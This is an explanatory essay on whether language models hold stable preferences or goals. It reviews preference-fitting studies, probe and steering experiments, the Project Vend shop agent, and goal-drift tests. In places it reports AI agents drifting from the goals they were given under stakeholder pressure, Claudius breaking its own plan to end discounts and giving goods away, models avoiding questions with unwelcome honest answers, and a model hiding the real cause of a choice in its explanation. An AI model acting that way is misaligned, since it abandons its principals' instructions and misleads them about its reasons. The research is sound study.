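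Poor planning can't fully explain the gap. The researchers used the one-off choices to predict the last round of each game, where there is nothing left to plan, and the models still earned more for themselves than predicted. The models may have different preferences in the two settings, or they may recognise a money-splitting question as a test of generosity, as Cook and colleagues suspected of the dictator game. The formula may also leave out something that matters in one setting but not the other. A researcher who used only the one-off choices would have concluded that these models care about their partners.

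In other trials, the researchers told the models what to value, using 24 personas with different priorities, so that they could check the estimates against the intended weights. The correlations between intended and estimated weights were between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games, but some estimates were far off. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

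Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than fixing the preferences at their targets or assuming near-perfect decisions. The fitted model also worked in other games without adjustment. It usually predicted choices at least as accurately as a planner that followed the persona's intended weights almost perfectly.

This is weaker evidence of lasting preferences than it looks. Each persona's instructions were in the prompt for every game, so the transfer may show only that the same instructions had similar effects. The researchers carried over the preference weights and the error settings together, so we can't tell which of them explains the transfer. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove a unique split between preferences and errors, and that they used only one wording for each game and persona. Either estimate could therefore include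 an effect of wording.

### Looking inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to suggest a way around the limits of what behaviour can reveal. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. Opposite motives would lead her to make the same move.

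If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Reading the code helps only if we know that a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a neural network have no names.

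Gilg and colleagues tried to find such a variable in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave the models pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, such as maths problems, stories and harmful requests, and recorded which task each model chose. They ranked the tasks by fitting a value to each, as Mazeika and colleagues did, and trained a probe to predict a task's value from the model's internal activity after it read the task. For Gemma, the predictions correlated with the fitted values at 0.87 for new tasks and 0.83 for topics missing from the training data. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

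The probe's weights define a direction in Gemma's internal activity, which the researchers call the preference vector. They steered Gemma by adding this vector while the model processed the description of one task and subtracting it while the model processed the other. Gemma chose the steered task anywhere from about 1% to about 99% of the time, depending on the direction and strength of the steering. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

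They also asked Gemma to play other characters, including a sadist who enjoys cruelty. The sadist's ranking of the tasks correlated with the ordinary assistant's at −0.15. A probe that only predicted what the assistant likes should therefore have done about as badly on the sadist, but the actual probe's predictions had a weak positive correlation with the sadist's choices (+0.24, or about 6% of the variation). Steering with the assistant's vector moved the choices of six characters from about 5% to about 95% on average.

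In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of a character, for example to say that she found talks on AI fascinating or dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons, Gemma's probe score shifted more for the task matching that sentence than for any of the other 49. The task text was identical each time, so the score doesn't depend on the task alone. An Echo could still produce this result if the biography's words changed its associations with the task.

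### What a shared direction does and does not prove

The steering results are evidence against the simplest no-preference view, that the model answers each prompt from its wording alone and nothing inside the model connects one choice with another. One direction in Gemma's activations predicts choices across many topics, and steering along it can change those choices when the model plays opposed characters. This is hard to explain unless the model evaluates different tasks in partly the same way.

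The sadist and the assistant seem to share part of a scale but not the values on it, just as two shops can use the same currency and charge very different prices. Sharing a scale doesn't imply that the model has one lasting ranking, and the difference in values fits the several-rankings reading better.

The direction may also measure something broader than preference. In both models, the same probe scored true statements clearly higher than false ones. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe generalises, but it could also mean that the direction tracks general approval.

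Steering shows that the direction can control Gemma's choices, but not that it normally does. Removing the direction from Gemma's activity changed only 1% to 2% of its choices, while removing a random direction changed 4% to 25%. The researchers suggest that the choice depends on many other directions too. Steering barely worked on Qwen in a test with only ten pairs of tasks, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

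Results were mixed for characters built in by further training. On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe predicted the preferences of eleven such characters better than the assistant's own preferences did. On a Qwen model trained to be a sadist, the probe did no better than chance.

The researchers also gave Gemma the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied its internal activity at the end of one prompt into the other. The copied activity reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When they renamed the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2, it still did so about 75% of the time. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the figure fell to 31%. So the activity seems to record both which task was chosen and its position.

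This resembles the split between order and preference in the numerical example, but the 31% doesn't measure a bias towards one position, because even a model that has chosen a task for good reasons has to track the task's position on the list to answer.

Probes don't avoid the identification problem either. Gilg and colleagues randomized the order of the tasks, which removes most of the effect of position. But if the wording of a task changed the model's choices, the probe learned to predict that effect along with any preference. The probe counts as a measure of liking rather than disliking only because the researchers assumed that the model chooses what it likes.

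### Tests that would separate the readings

With assumptions like these in the open, the three readings make different predictions.

| Test | Heuristics reading | No-preference reading | Several-rankings reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for order, then repeat with new labels and reworded options | Preference returns, order premium may change | Preference changes or stays near zero | Preference returns while the task stays the same |
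| Write new problems on many topics, each with gain and loss wording | Loss wording pushes the same way everywhere | Direction and size depend on the words | Wording switches between a few recurring rankings |
| Ask for all comparisons in one conversation, and repeat it many times | One order, with swaps near ties | No recurring order, or one that follows from the first answer | The same few complete orders recur |
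| Estimate preferences in one task and predict choices in another | Works once the second task's biases are known | Works only where the tasks share words | Works within a context, fails between some contexts |
| Train a probe on gain wording and apply it to loss wording | Scores hold while choices shift | Scores move with the words | Scores change with the character or the task |

The probe test would show whether wording changes the evaluation or a later step. If a probe trained on gain wording gave a program the same score under loss wording, but the model's choice changed, the distortion would have to come after the evaluation, which would be good evidence for a Flincher. If the score changed along with the choice, we would learn less, because a shortcut can also affect the evaluation.

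In each test that changes the wording, the researcher should also tell the model that a coin toss decided which wording it got, so that the model can't infer anything from the choice.

The tests on new topics are the hardest for an Echo to pass by imitation. An Echo could pass one test through luck or borrowed habit. But if it always treated losses the same way, even on problems unlike anything in its training, and predicted its own choices from one task to the next, it would have something very close to a ranking with a shortcut. An Echo that passed all the tests would be nearly the same as the Flincher.

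No test in the table rules out the anti-rational twin, because the twin would give the same answers on every one. Instructions help somewhat. When Gilg and colleagues told a model "you adore cheese", it became more likely to choose tasks about cheese, and the probe's scores for those tasks rose too. If we accept that the instruction made the model like cheese, at least for that conversation, then liking something made the model more likely to choose it. This is still an assumption, but we make the same one about the person with the umbrella.

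## Do models act on the preferences they report?

In most of the experiments so far, a model only compared options and named one. A person who prefers pandas to cockroaches may also recommend a panda charity to a friend, or work a late shift to raise money for one. If a model's ranking guides its decisions, it should also affect what the model does when nobody is asking it to compare outcomes. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, what people say they prefer, from *revealed preferences*, what their choices imply.

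### Principles and stories

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for gaps between the principles that models endorse and the choices they make in short stories. They wrote 23 general questions and paired each with several stories. GPT-4.1 agreed, for example, that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In stories where it controlled a self-driving car, it swerved into one person to save five pedestrians but refused to swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the principle.

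They measure the size of a gap as

D = |P(A | story) − P(A)|

Each model answered ten rewordings of a general question and made choices in a set of stories. The share of rewordings in which it endorsed a principle differed from the share of stories in which its choice fit that principle by an average of 37.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 35.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a gap of 37.1 points, a model that always endorsed a principle would follow it in about 63% of the stories.

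Some of these gaps are not inconsistencies. Someone can consistently accept killing one person to save five but reject killing two. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which is about other people's preferences, not the model's. But in the stories that go with it, GPT-4.1 answered as "Peter" by choosing a very attractive partner with a lower income. As "Kate", whose looks and salary matched Peter's, it chose an average-looking partner with a higher income. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed. The model may have been predicting what a typical man or woman would do, but its explanation still left out the cause.

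The stories are also imaginary. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model steering a fictional car faces no actual choice, so the experiment compares one kind of stated preference with another.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In *Mind the Gap*, letting models answer neutrally when stating their values brought their stated rankings much closer to their forced choices in stories, because the weak comparisons dropped out. When models could answer neutrally in the stories, the correlation between stated rankings and story choices fell to around zero or below, because many models kept giving neutral answers.

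### Advice and refusals

A study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has a clearer link to what users experience. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model which of two "entities" had the most positive impact on the world, drawing on 72 entities whose type they don't disclose. Each model answered all 2,556 pairs five times, with the order alternating, and also ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. The ranking from the pairs correlated with the list at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. When the researchers asked for alphabetical order instead, the models produced it almost perfectly, and it was unrelated to their ranking by impact.

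In separate conversations, a user said they had won $1,000 in the lottery and asked which of two entities should get the money. The models' advice correlated with their rankings at 0.94 to 0.98, although they could not see their earlier answers.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the two questions are so similar. Anyone who believes that a charity does the most good will recommend giving to it, whether or not they care about its work. The result shows that a model's judgment of the entities carries over into its advice, but not that the model wants the money to go to one of them.

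Refusals are better evidence because a model can refuse without being asked to rank anything. The researchers' software repeated each donation question up to 100 times until it got a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user who asks about two low-ranked entities is therefore less likely to get any advice, and won't know why. But the cause may not be preference. If the low-ranked entities were also more controversial, training to avoid controversy could have both lowered their rank and made the models more reluctant to discuss them.

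### Choosing a task and then doing it

To give choices consequences, Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Three tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same output length, most models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models, although among the nine that didn't reason before answering, this trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

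A preference for shorter answers can't explain this, because the creative tasks were just as long. The models might instead be avoiding mistakes, since a list of 160 temperature conversions has more chances for error than a list of 80, and metaphors can't be incorrect in that way.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was −310 Elo points, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. Their favourites were almost always what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write whatever they liked and then working out which questions would produce that kind of text. The Echo, the imaginary chooser with no ranking, could show the same taste. If its associations lead it towards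 reflective essays about memory and stillness, they may also lead it towards questions that call for such essays.

Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the chosen task gives models a reason to choose truthfully, much as paying people according to their choices does in economic experiments. That works for people because we already know that they want money and dislike boring work. But the experiment is meant to test whether a model minds sorting 160 words, so we can't assume beforehand that it does.

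Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (*Motivation in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked five models, now fairly old, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In separate conversations, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. A language model judge also tended to give better marks to their work on tasks with higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.33.

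Ability could explain much of this. One of the tasks was to count from 1 to 1 billion, and a model can predict that it will do this badly. Its motivation rating may therefore be partly a prediction of its performance. To separate motivation from expected performance, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only the stakes.

Nahum and colleagues tried to change how hard models worked by adding a sentence before the task. Models put in less effort after reading that the task was meaningless, or that it was probably too hard and there was no point in trying, but these sentences are close to instructions not to try. A promised $1,000 reward and other encouragements had mixed effects on the work. Telling the model it could lose money raised effort and performance more than promising the reward did in every model except Llama, a pattern that resembles loss aversion. But neither the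 promised reward nor the threatened loss involved an outcome that the researchers had first found the model to prefer.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank higher?

Slama and colleagues tested whether the rankings they had already measured predicted how accurately the models did a task. The models answered yes/no questions about short passages for a user who was competing for $1,000 and promised to donate it to a named entity. Two models were more accurate when the prize would go to an entity they ranked higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 across the 72 entities. One tended to be less accurate for entities it ranked higher, and two showed no clear pattern.

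Even the clearest effect was tiny. The model with the correlation of 0.64 was correct 88.9% of the time for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. A high correlation means that accuracy rose fairly steadily along the ranking, but it doesn't measure the size of the rise.

The researchers then tried longer tasks in which models could run code and search the web. They used 53 problems from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 16 hacking exercises from Cybench. Success would bring a donation to one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred entities. They found no significant difference between the two conditions for any model.

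They describe these tests as too small to detect small effects. For each group of entities, each model made 1,325 attempts at the GAIA problems and 400 at the hacking exercises. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups could be as large as 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for hacking. The tests could not have detected an effect of half a point, like the one on the reading questions. The results make it unlikely that any of the models was engaged in large-scale sabotage of work for entities it ranked low.

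Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more sensitive test. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit rankings to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Three of the four domains compared saving lives across religions, nationalities or animal species, and the fourth compared government policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain. Some of the models' preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, were probably not intended by any developer.

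The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, compared the two texts from each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

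If the models cared about the prize, the text written for the preferred outcome should win more than half the time. Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a change in quality.

| Difference between the two prompts | Text expected to reflect the change | Share of wins, ties excluded | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
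| Added plea for the best possible work | With the plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome produced no reliable gain in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort worked in 25. The plea made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, whereas the preferred outcome added about 2. The models could have done better for preferred outcomes, because their texts for those outcomes were no better than the ordinary texts that the plea improved on.

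The outcomes were also often far apart in the ranking. A model might be writing for 60 giant pandas in one prompt and a single cockroach in the other. Larger gaps didn't reliably produce more wins, and neither did the promise of saving 1,000 people. Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing in the essay task, and the result was the same.

The experiment can't exclude a small effect. Judges tied on more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, leaving 3,865. Even the top of the 95% range, 53.6%, is less than 4 points above chance, compared with about 27 for the plea. The researchers also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

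### Did the models believe in the prize?

A sponsor who will save 1,000 lives if an essay wins a contest isn't very believable. A model that recognised the scenario as invented would have no reason to work harder, however much it valued the lives. The prompt also ended by telling the model to ignore the sponsor in its text and "focus solely on the essay topic", which the model could take as advice to forget about the prize.

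Zhou and Ackerman can answer that harmful outcomes did change the writing when they appeared in the same kind of prompt. When a win would fund something like bioweapons research, the models wrote worse texts than when the competition had no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models must therefore have processed the sentence about the sponsor. Ackerman adds that the models seldom seemed to doubt the scenario in their written reasoning, and much more often took it at face value.

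This shows that the models didn't ignore the prize, but not that they believed it was real. A model can react to the word "bioweapons" in a story it knows is fiction, just as it may decline to write a fictional character's instructions for making a bomb. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of belief, but it comes from a single task, and a model may not write down every doubt.

The harm result also complicates the conclusion that preferred outcomes don't affect effort. The researchers picked the harmful outcomes themselves and never asked the models to rank them. If the models would have ranked bioweapons research last, then an outcome they disliked did change how well they wrote. The main experiment hints at the same effect. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in ranking, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to the policy comparisons,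 where models seemed to write worse for policies they disliked rather than better for ones they liked. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty.

There is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve preferences. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that doesn't quite refuse may still write a weaker text. Ranking the harmful outcomes along with the others would help to separate these explanations. If the quality of the writing fell steadily as outcomes ranked lower, the ranking would help explain the quality, but if it fell only for outcomes that normally trigger refusals, the training would be the more likely cause.

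### Why might a ranking leave effort unchanged?

One possibility is that the models never had a preference. The Echo's associations with the words determine its choice between 60 pandas and a cockroach, but its essay on school uniforms depends mostly on its associations with school uniforms. It would therefore make orderly choices and write equally good essays for either prize, which is what Zhou and Ackerman found. Slama and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that preferences that come from learned associations produce consistent rankings but have weak effects on behaviour.

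Training could also have taught models to put in the same effort whoever benefits. A conscientious translator doesn't translate better for clients she likes, even if she has strong opinions about them. Human raters judge an answer by its quality rather than the cause it serves, so training on their ratings would encourage the same habit. Since models do better work when the prompt pleads for effort, the habit would have to be one of doing ordinary work unless asked for more. Researchers could check by giving the same test to versions of a model with more and less of this training, as Slama and colleagues suggest. If the habit hides a preference, the preference should have a larger effect in the versions with less training.

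Zhou and Ackerman favour a third interpretation, that the rankings are real but do not motivate the models. They conclude that troubling preferences found in choice tests are "not necessarily a safety concern". This is too reassuring if it applies to more than how hard a model works. In the donation study, the models' judgments directly affected their advice, and a biased recommendation takes no more effort than a fair one. A model that ranks some nationalities above others could do harm when it chooses between applicants, even if it would write equally good essays for both.

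A ranking that guides choices can count as a preference even if it never makes the model try harder. But neither study tested whether its rankings stay the same when the same outcomes are described differently. Slama and colleagues changed the question but kept the names of the entities. Zhou and Ackerman used the same wording for each outcome in both the choices and the competitions.

The null result is therefore strong evidence that offering these models an outcome they rank highly does not make them write noticeably better. It is much weaker evidence against preferences in general, because a model may not adjust the quality of its writing unless the prompt mentions quality. A better test would let models choose how much work to do. A model could pick between sorting 20 words to save one panda and sorting 160 words to save 60, and then have to do the sorting. Wang and colleagues have already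 measured how often models pick the longer of two such lists when no prize is attached. If the prize made models pick the longer list more often, and did so in proportion to its place in their rankings, the rankings would have some influence on what models do. The test would work only if the models believed that their choice would save pandas.

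## When is it right to say that an AI agent has a goal?

If a prize made a model choose longer lists to sort, we would know that an outcome influences what it does. People usually mean more than that when they say an AI agent has a goal. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a web browser, that it uses over many steps. Someone who puts an agent in charge of a shop expects it to keep trying to make a profit next week, when new customers ask for different things. Philosophers disagree about when such an expectation amounts to a true claim about what the agent wants.

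### Three standards for having a desire

Interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, treats beliefs and desires as a way of explaining behaviour. An agent wants a profit, whatever its inner workings, if we can explain its actions well by assuming that it is rational, wants a profit and holds suitable beliefs. Dennett adds that this explanation must work better than one that treats the system as a physical object or a designed device. This condition is meant to rule out thermostats, since "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behaviour as well as "it wants the room to be warm" does.

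Dispositionalists define a desire by what an agent would do. For the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if the agent's beliefs were true. The definition includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so a shopkeeper who would give away the stock to anyone who asked politely has only a weak disposition to make a profit, even if nobody asks. But a shopkeeper who believes that free samples attract buyers can hand them out and still want a profit. Some dispositionalists also require conscious experience, which would make agents without it borderline cases at best.

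Under representationalism, whether an agent has a goal depends on its inner states. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required these states to have meaning, cause behaviour, and mostly fit common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires, such as that people try to get what they want.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing agents meet nearly all of these standards. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. Each agent has a text file of its goals, plans and observations, and a language model reads parts of the file to plan the agent's day. One agent's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. An interpretationist can point out that little besides this goal explains why the agent had all these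 conversations. A representationalist can point to the sentence about the party in the agent's file, which has a meaning and helped to cause the plan.

A dispositionalist should hesitate to say the agent had a goal, because we don't learn from the party whether it would have kept planning if its neighbours had begged it to cancel. A sentence in a file also doesn't meet Fodor's standard, because an agent could keep the sentence there for weeks while something else guided its behaviour.

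It is harder to say whether a chatbot without such a file has a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change to a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers.

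An interpretationist can easily accept separate agents, because an explanation only has to work for the behaviour it covers. But then an agent whose software regularly clears its context, the text that the model can process at one time, becomes a series of short-lived agents. A single goal of pleasing the user would last through these resets, but it could explain almost any answer after the fact, so it is useful only if it predicts something that rival explanations don't.

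Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find it easier to settle the question, because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity. The results so far are mixed. The "preference vector" in Gemma can change the model's choices but may not be what normally produces them.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to him only because the original author did, and they argue that much of the new text models write can get its meaning from human text in the same way. But models also seem to invent names for new things. A model might write a piece of software, give it a name no human author has used, and then discuss it by that name. The simplest explanation is that the model intended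 the name to refer to the software. For an interpretationist, this is evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions.

This evidence concerns intentions that may last only a few sentences. A model could intend to refer to the software now and have no aim that lasts until tomorrow.

### Goals or transitions?

Nottingham would describe an agent by its probabilities of moving from one state to another instead of by its goals. Suppose a shop's agent has two states, offering discounts and not offering them. On a day without discounts, it has a 30% chance of starting them. On a day with discounts, it has a 10% chance of stopping. Then a spell without discounts lasts 1/0.3, or about three days, on average, and the agent offers discounts on 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of days in the long run. We can make these predictions without saying that the agent has a goal.

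But an agent with a goal has such probabilities too. Knowing the goal helps us predict how they will change when circumstances do. If the wholesaler doubles its prices, an agent that wants a profit should stop discounts sooner and restart them less often. We couldn't predict this from the figures of 30% and 10% alone, and would have to watch the agent again to find the new ones. If the figures stay the same even when discounts cause heavy losses, saying that the agent wants a profit adds nothing to the two numbers.

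One reader of Nottingham's post agreed that models don't maximise a utility function, but attributed this to their training rather than the randomness of their output. The reader argued that models learn from random text and short snippets of people's behaviour, not from complete sequences of actions by a rational agent. If that is the reason, training models on long tasks with clear aims might make it more accurate over time to describe them as having goals.

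### Weights, prompts and contexts

An agent's behaviour can come from a goal in any of three places, and the goal lasts for a different time in each.

| Where the goal sits | What puts it there | How long it lasts | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the model's learned parameters | Training | Through every conversation, until further training | Vary the instructions and see whether the same aim returns |
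| Prompt | The business or person who sets up the agent | As long as the software keeps sending the instruction | Change the instruction and keep the history |
| Context | Users' messages and the agent's own earlier actions | Until the software clears the text | Clear the history and keep the instruction |

A goal can move between these places. For example, an agent may write a decision in a notes file, which the software can load into later contexts. Even a goal in the prompt depends on the weights, because training makes the model follow instructions. Similarly, an employee can work hard for a company's profit because she wants to do her job well, without caring about the profit itself.

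The disagreement about preferences matters most for a goal in the model's weights, since wording and conversation history can't put it there. Orderly choices, such as those in *Utility Engineering*, are not enough to show that a model has such a goal, because models in the prize competitions didn't write noticeably better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly.

For an agent that runs for weeks, the three readings make different predictions.

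| Reading | Over several weeks | When the software clears the context | When someone blocks a cause of lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Lapses in predictable ways and returns to the same aim | Same aim, same lapses | The aim shows more clearly |
| No preference | Follows recent messages or copies its own earlier behaviour | The direction is lost unless the prompt or notes restore it | Behaviour changes, but no particular aim appears |
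| Several rankings | Moves between a few recognisable aims | The new situation selects an aim | Another familiar aim may take over |

Several quiet weeks can't separate the readings, because the Echo will also look steady while its instructions and its customers' requests stay the same.

### The shop that went back to discounts

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Under its prompt, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius found products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, so Claudius also kept notes.

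Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

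Anthropic reports that Claudius announced it would end discount codes and then returned to offering them. It doesn't report how many codes Claudius issued in between, so Claudius may never have stopped giving discounts. Nor does it report whether the plan was in Claudius's notes when the next customer asked. Claudius may have lost track of the plan, since Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial problems. A person who forgets a decision hasn't changed their goal, so this explanation is compatible with all three readings.

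If Claudius still had the plan in its context, the readings explain its return to discounts differently. On the heuristics reading, it aimed at profit but gave too much weight to the customer in front of it. On the no-preference reading, a message criticising discounts led to a reply against them and a request for a discount led to a discount, with no decision behind either reply. On the several-rankings reading, Claudius acted as a shopkeeper who put profit first when the talk was about the business, and as an assistant who put the customer first when it got a friendly request.

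Other events in the shop don't fit easily with any of these explanations. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Selling it would have made money and pleased the customer, so neither an excessive weight on requests nor a switch to the assistant's ranking explains why Claudius didn't accept the offer. Poor planning might explain it. The no-preference reading doesn't easily explain why Claudius refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. If it had simply gone along with the latest message, it would have agreed to those requests too, but some limits, probably from training, held up under pressure.

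Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that chatbots might have the goal of pleasing the user, and this fits the discounts well. Claudius agreed with the critic and then with the customers. Anthropic similarly speculates that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the stronger goal is in the weights and the profit goal is only in the prompt.

The shop's second phase gives some support to this idea. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, took over the shop with better tools. Anthropic also added a manager agent named Seymour Cash to pressure Claudius to perform. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole revenue from a sale. It also approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment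 of customers about eight times as often as it denied them.

If Claudius and Cash had a lasting tendency to be generous, we would expect blocking discounts to shift their generosity to another route, such as refunds. Cash's prompt gave it a different role, but it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic writes that the two shared many blind spots. The evidence for such a tendency is still weak because several things changed at once. The business grew, and more sales can bring more refunds. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

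Anthropic reported that making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped most. The heuristics reading predicts this, because a required check makes a hasty answer less likely. But the Echo might improve too, since a prompt full of cost figures makes a sensible price the likely continuation. To separate the explanations, Anthropic could give copies of Claudius the same customer request, with and without its own plan to end discounts in the context. If the plan made no difference, forgetting could not be the cause.

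### Experiments on goal drift

An experiment can repeat such a situation many times and change one thing at a time. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal its instructions gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm, where an agent bought and sold stocks over a series of quarters. The prompt set one goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while news stories and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders pushed the agent towards a competing one, such as profit. None of these messages directly ordered the agent to change its goal.

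The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that went into stocks fitting the goal in the baseline, and φ_e is the share under pressure, then

GD = φ_b − φ_e

with negative values counted as zero. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift score of 0.2. They ran each test with 20 random seeds, which varied details such as the choice of messages.

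When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was lower emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal "your one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the drift under the plain prompt may therefore have been a reasonable response to unclear instructions. A fund manager who kept receiving complaints about pollution might well conclude that the firm no longer wanted profit regardless of the pollution.

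The models drifted further from profit than from lower emissions, which hints at a goal in the weights. But the two sets of messages also differed. Arike and colleagues did not set out to study goals in the weights, and they don't claim to know whether the weights or the messages caused the gap. They found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, the qualities developers train chatbots to have.

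In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens) and drifted only slightly, failing to sell some of the old ones. Agents generally drifted more by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

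To find out why, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they instead kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of random replies. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of behaviour in their context, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

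Such copying can look like a goal. An agent that has bought oil stocks for 30 quarters buys more of them, much as a person who remembers an arbitrary first price sticks to it. But the agent's goal is stored in its context, so restarting the agent with an empty context would erase it.

Newer models resist ordinary pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with more recent models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each experiment ten times. They measured drift from the current portfolio, so that an agent could recover, with

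GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget. An agent with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, every model stayed at or near zero for 30 quarters under pressure.

The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer run that included a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones.

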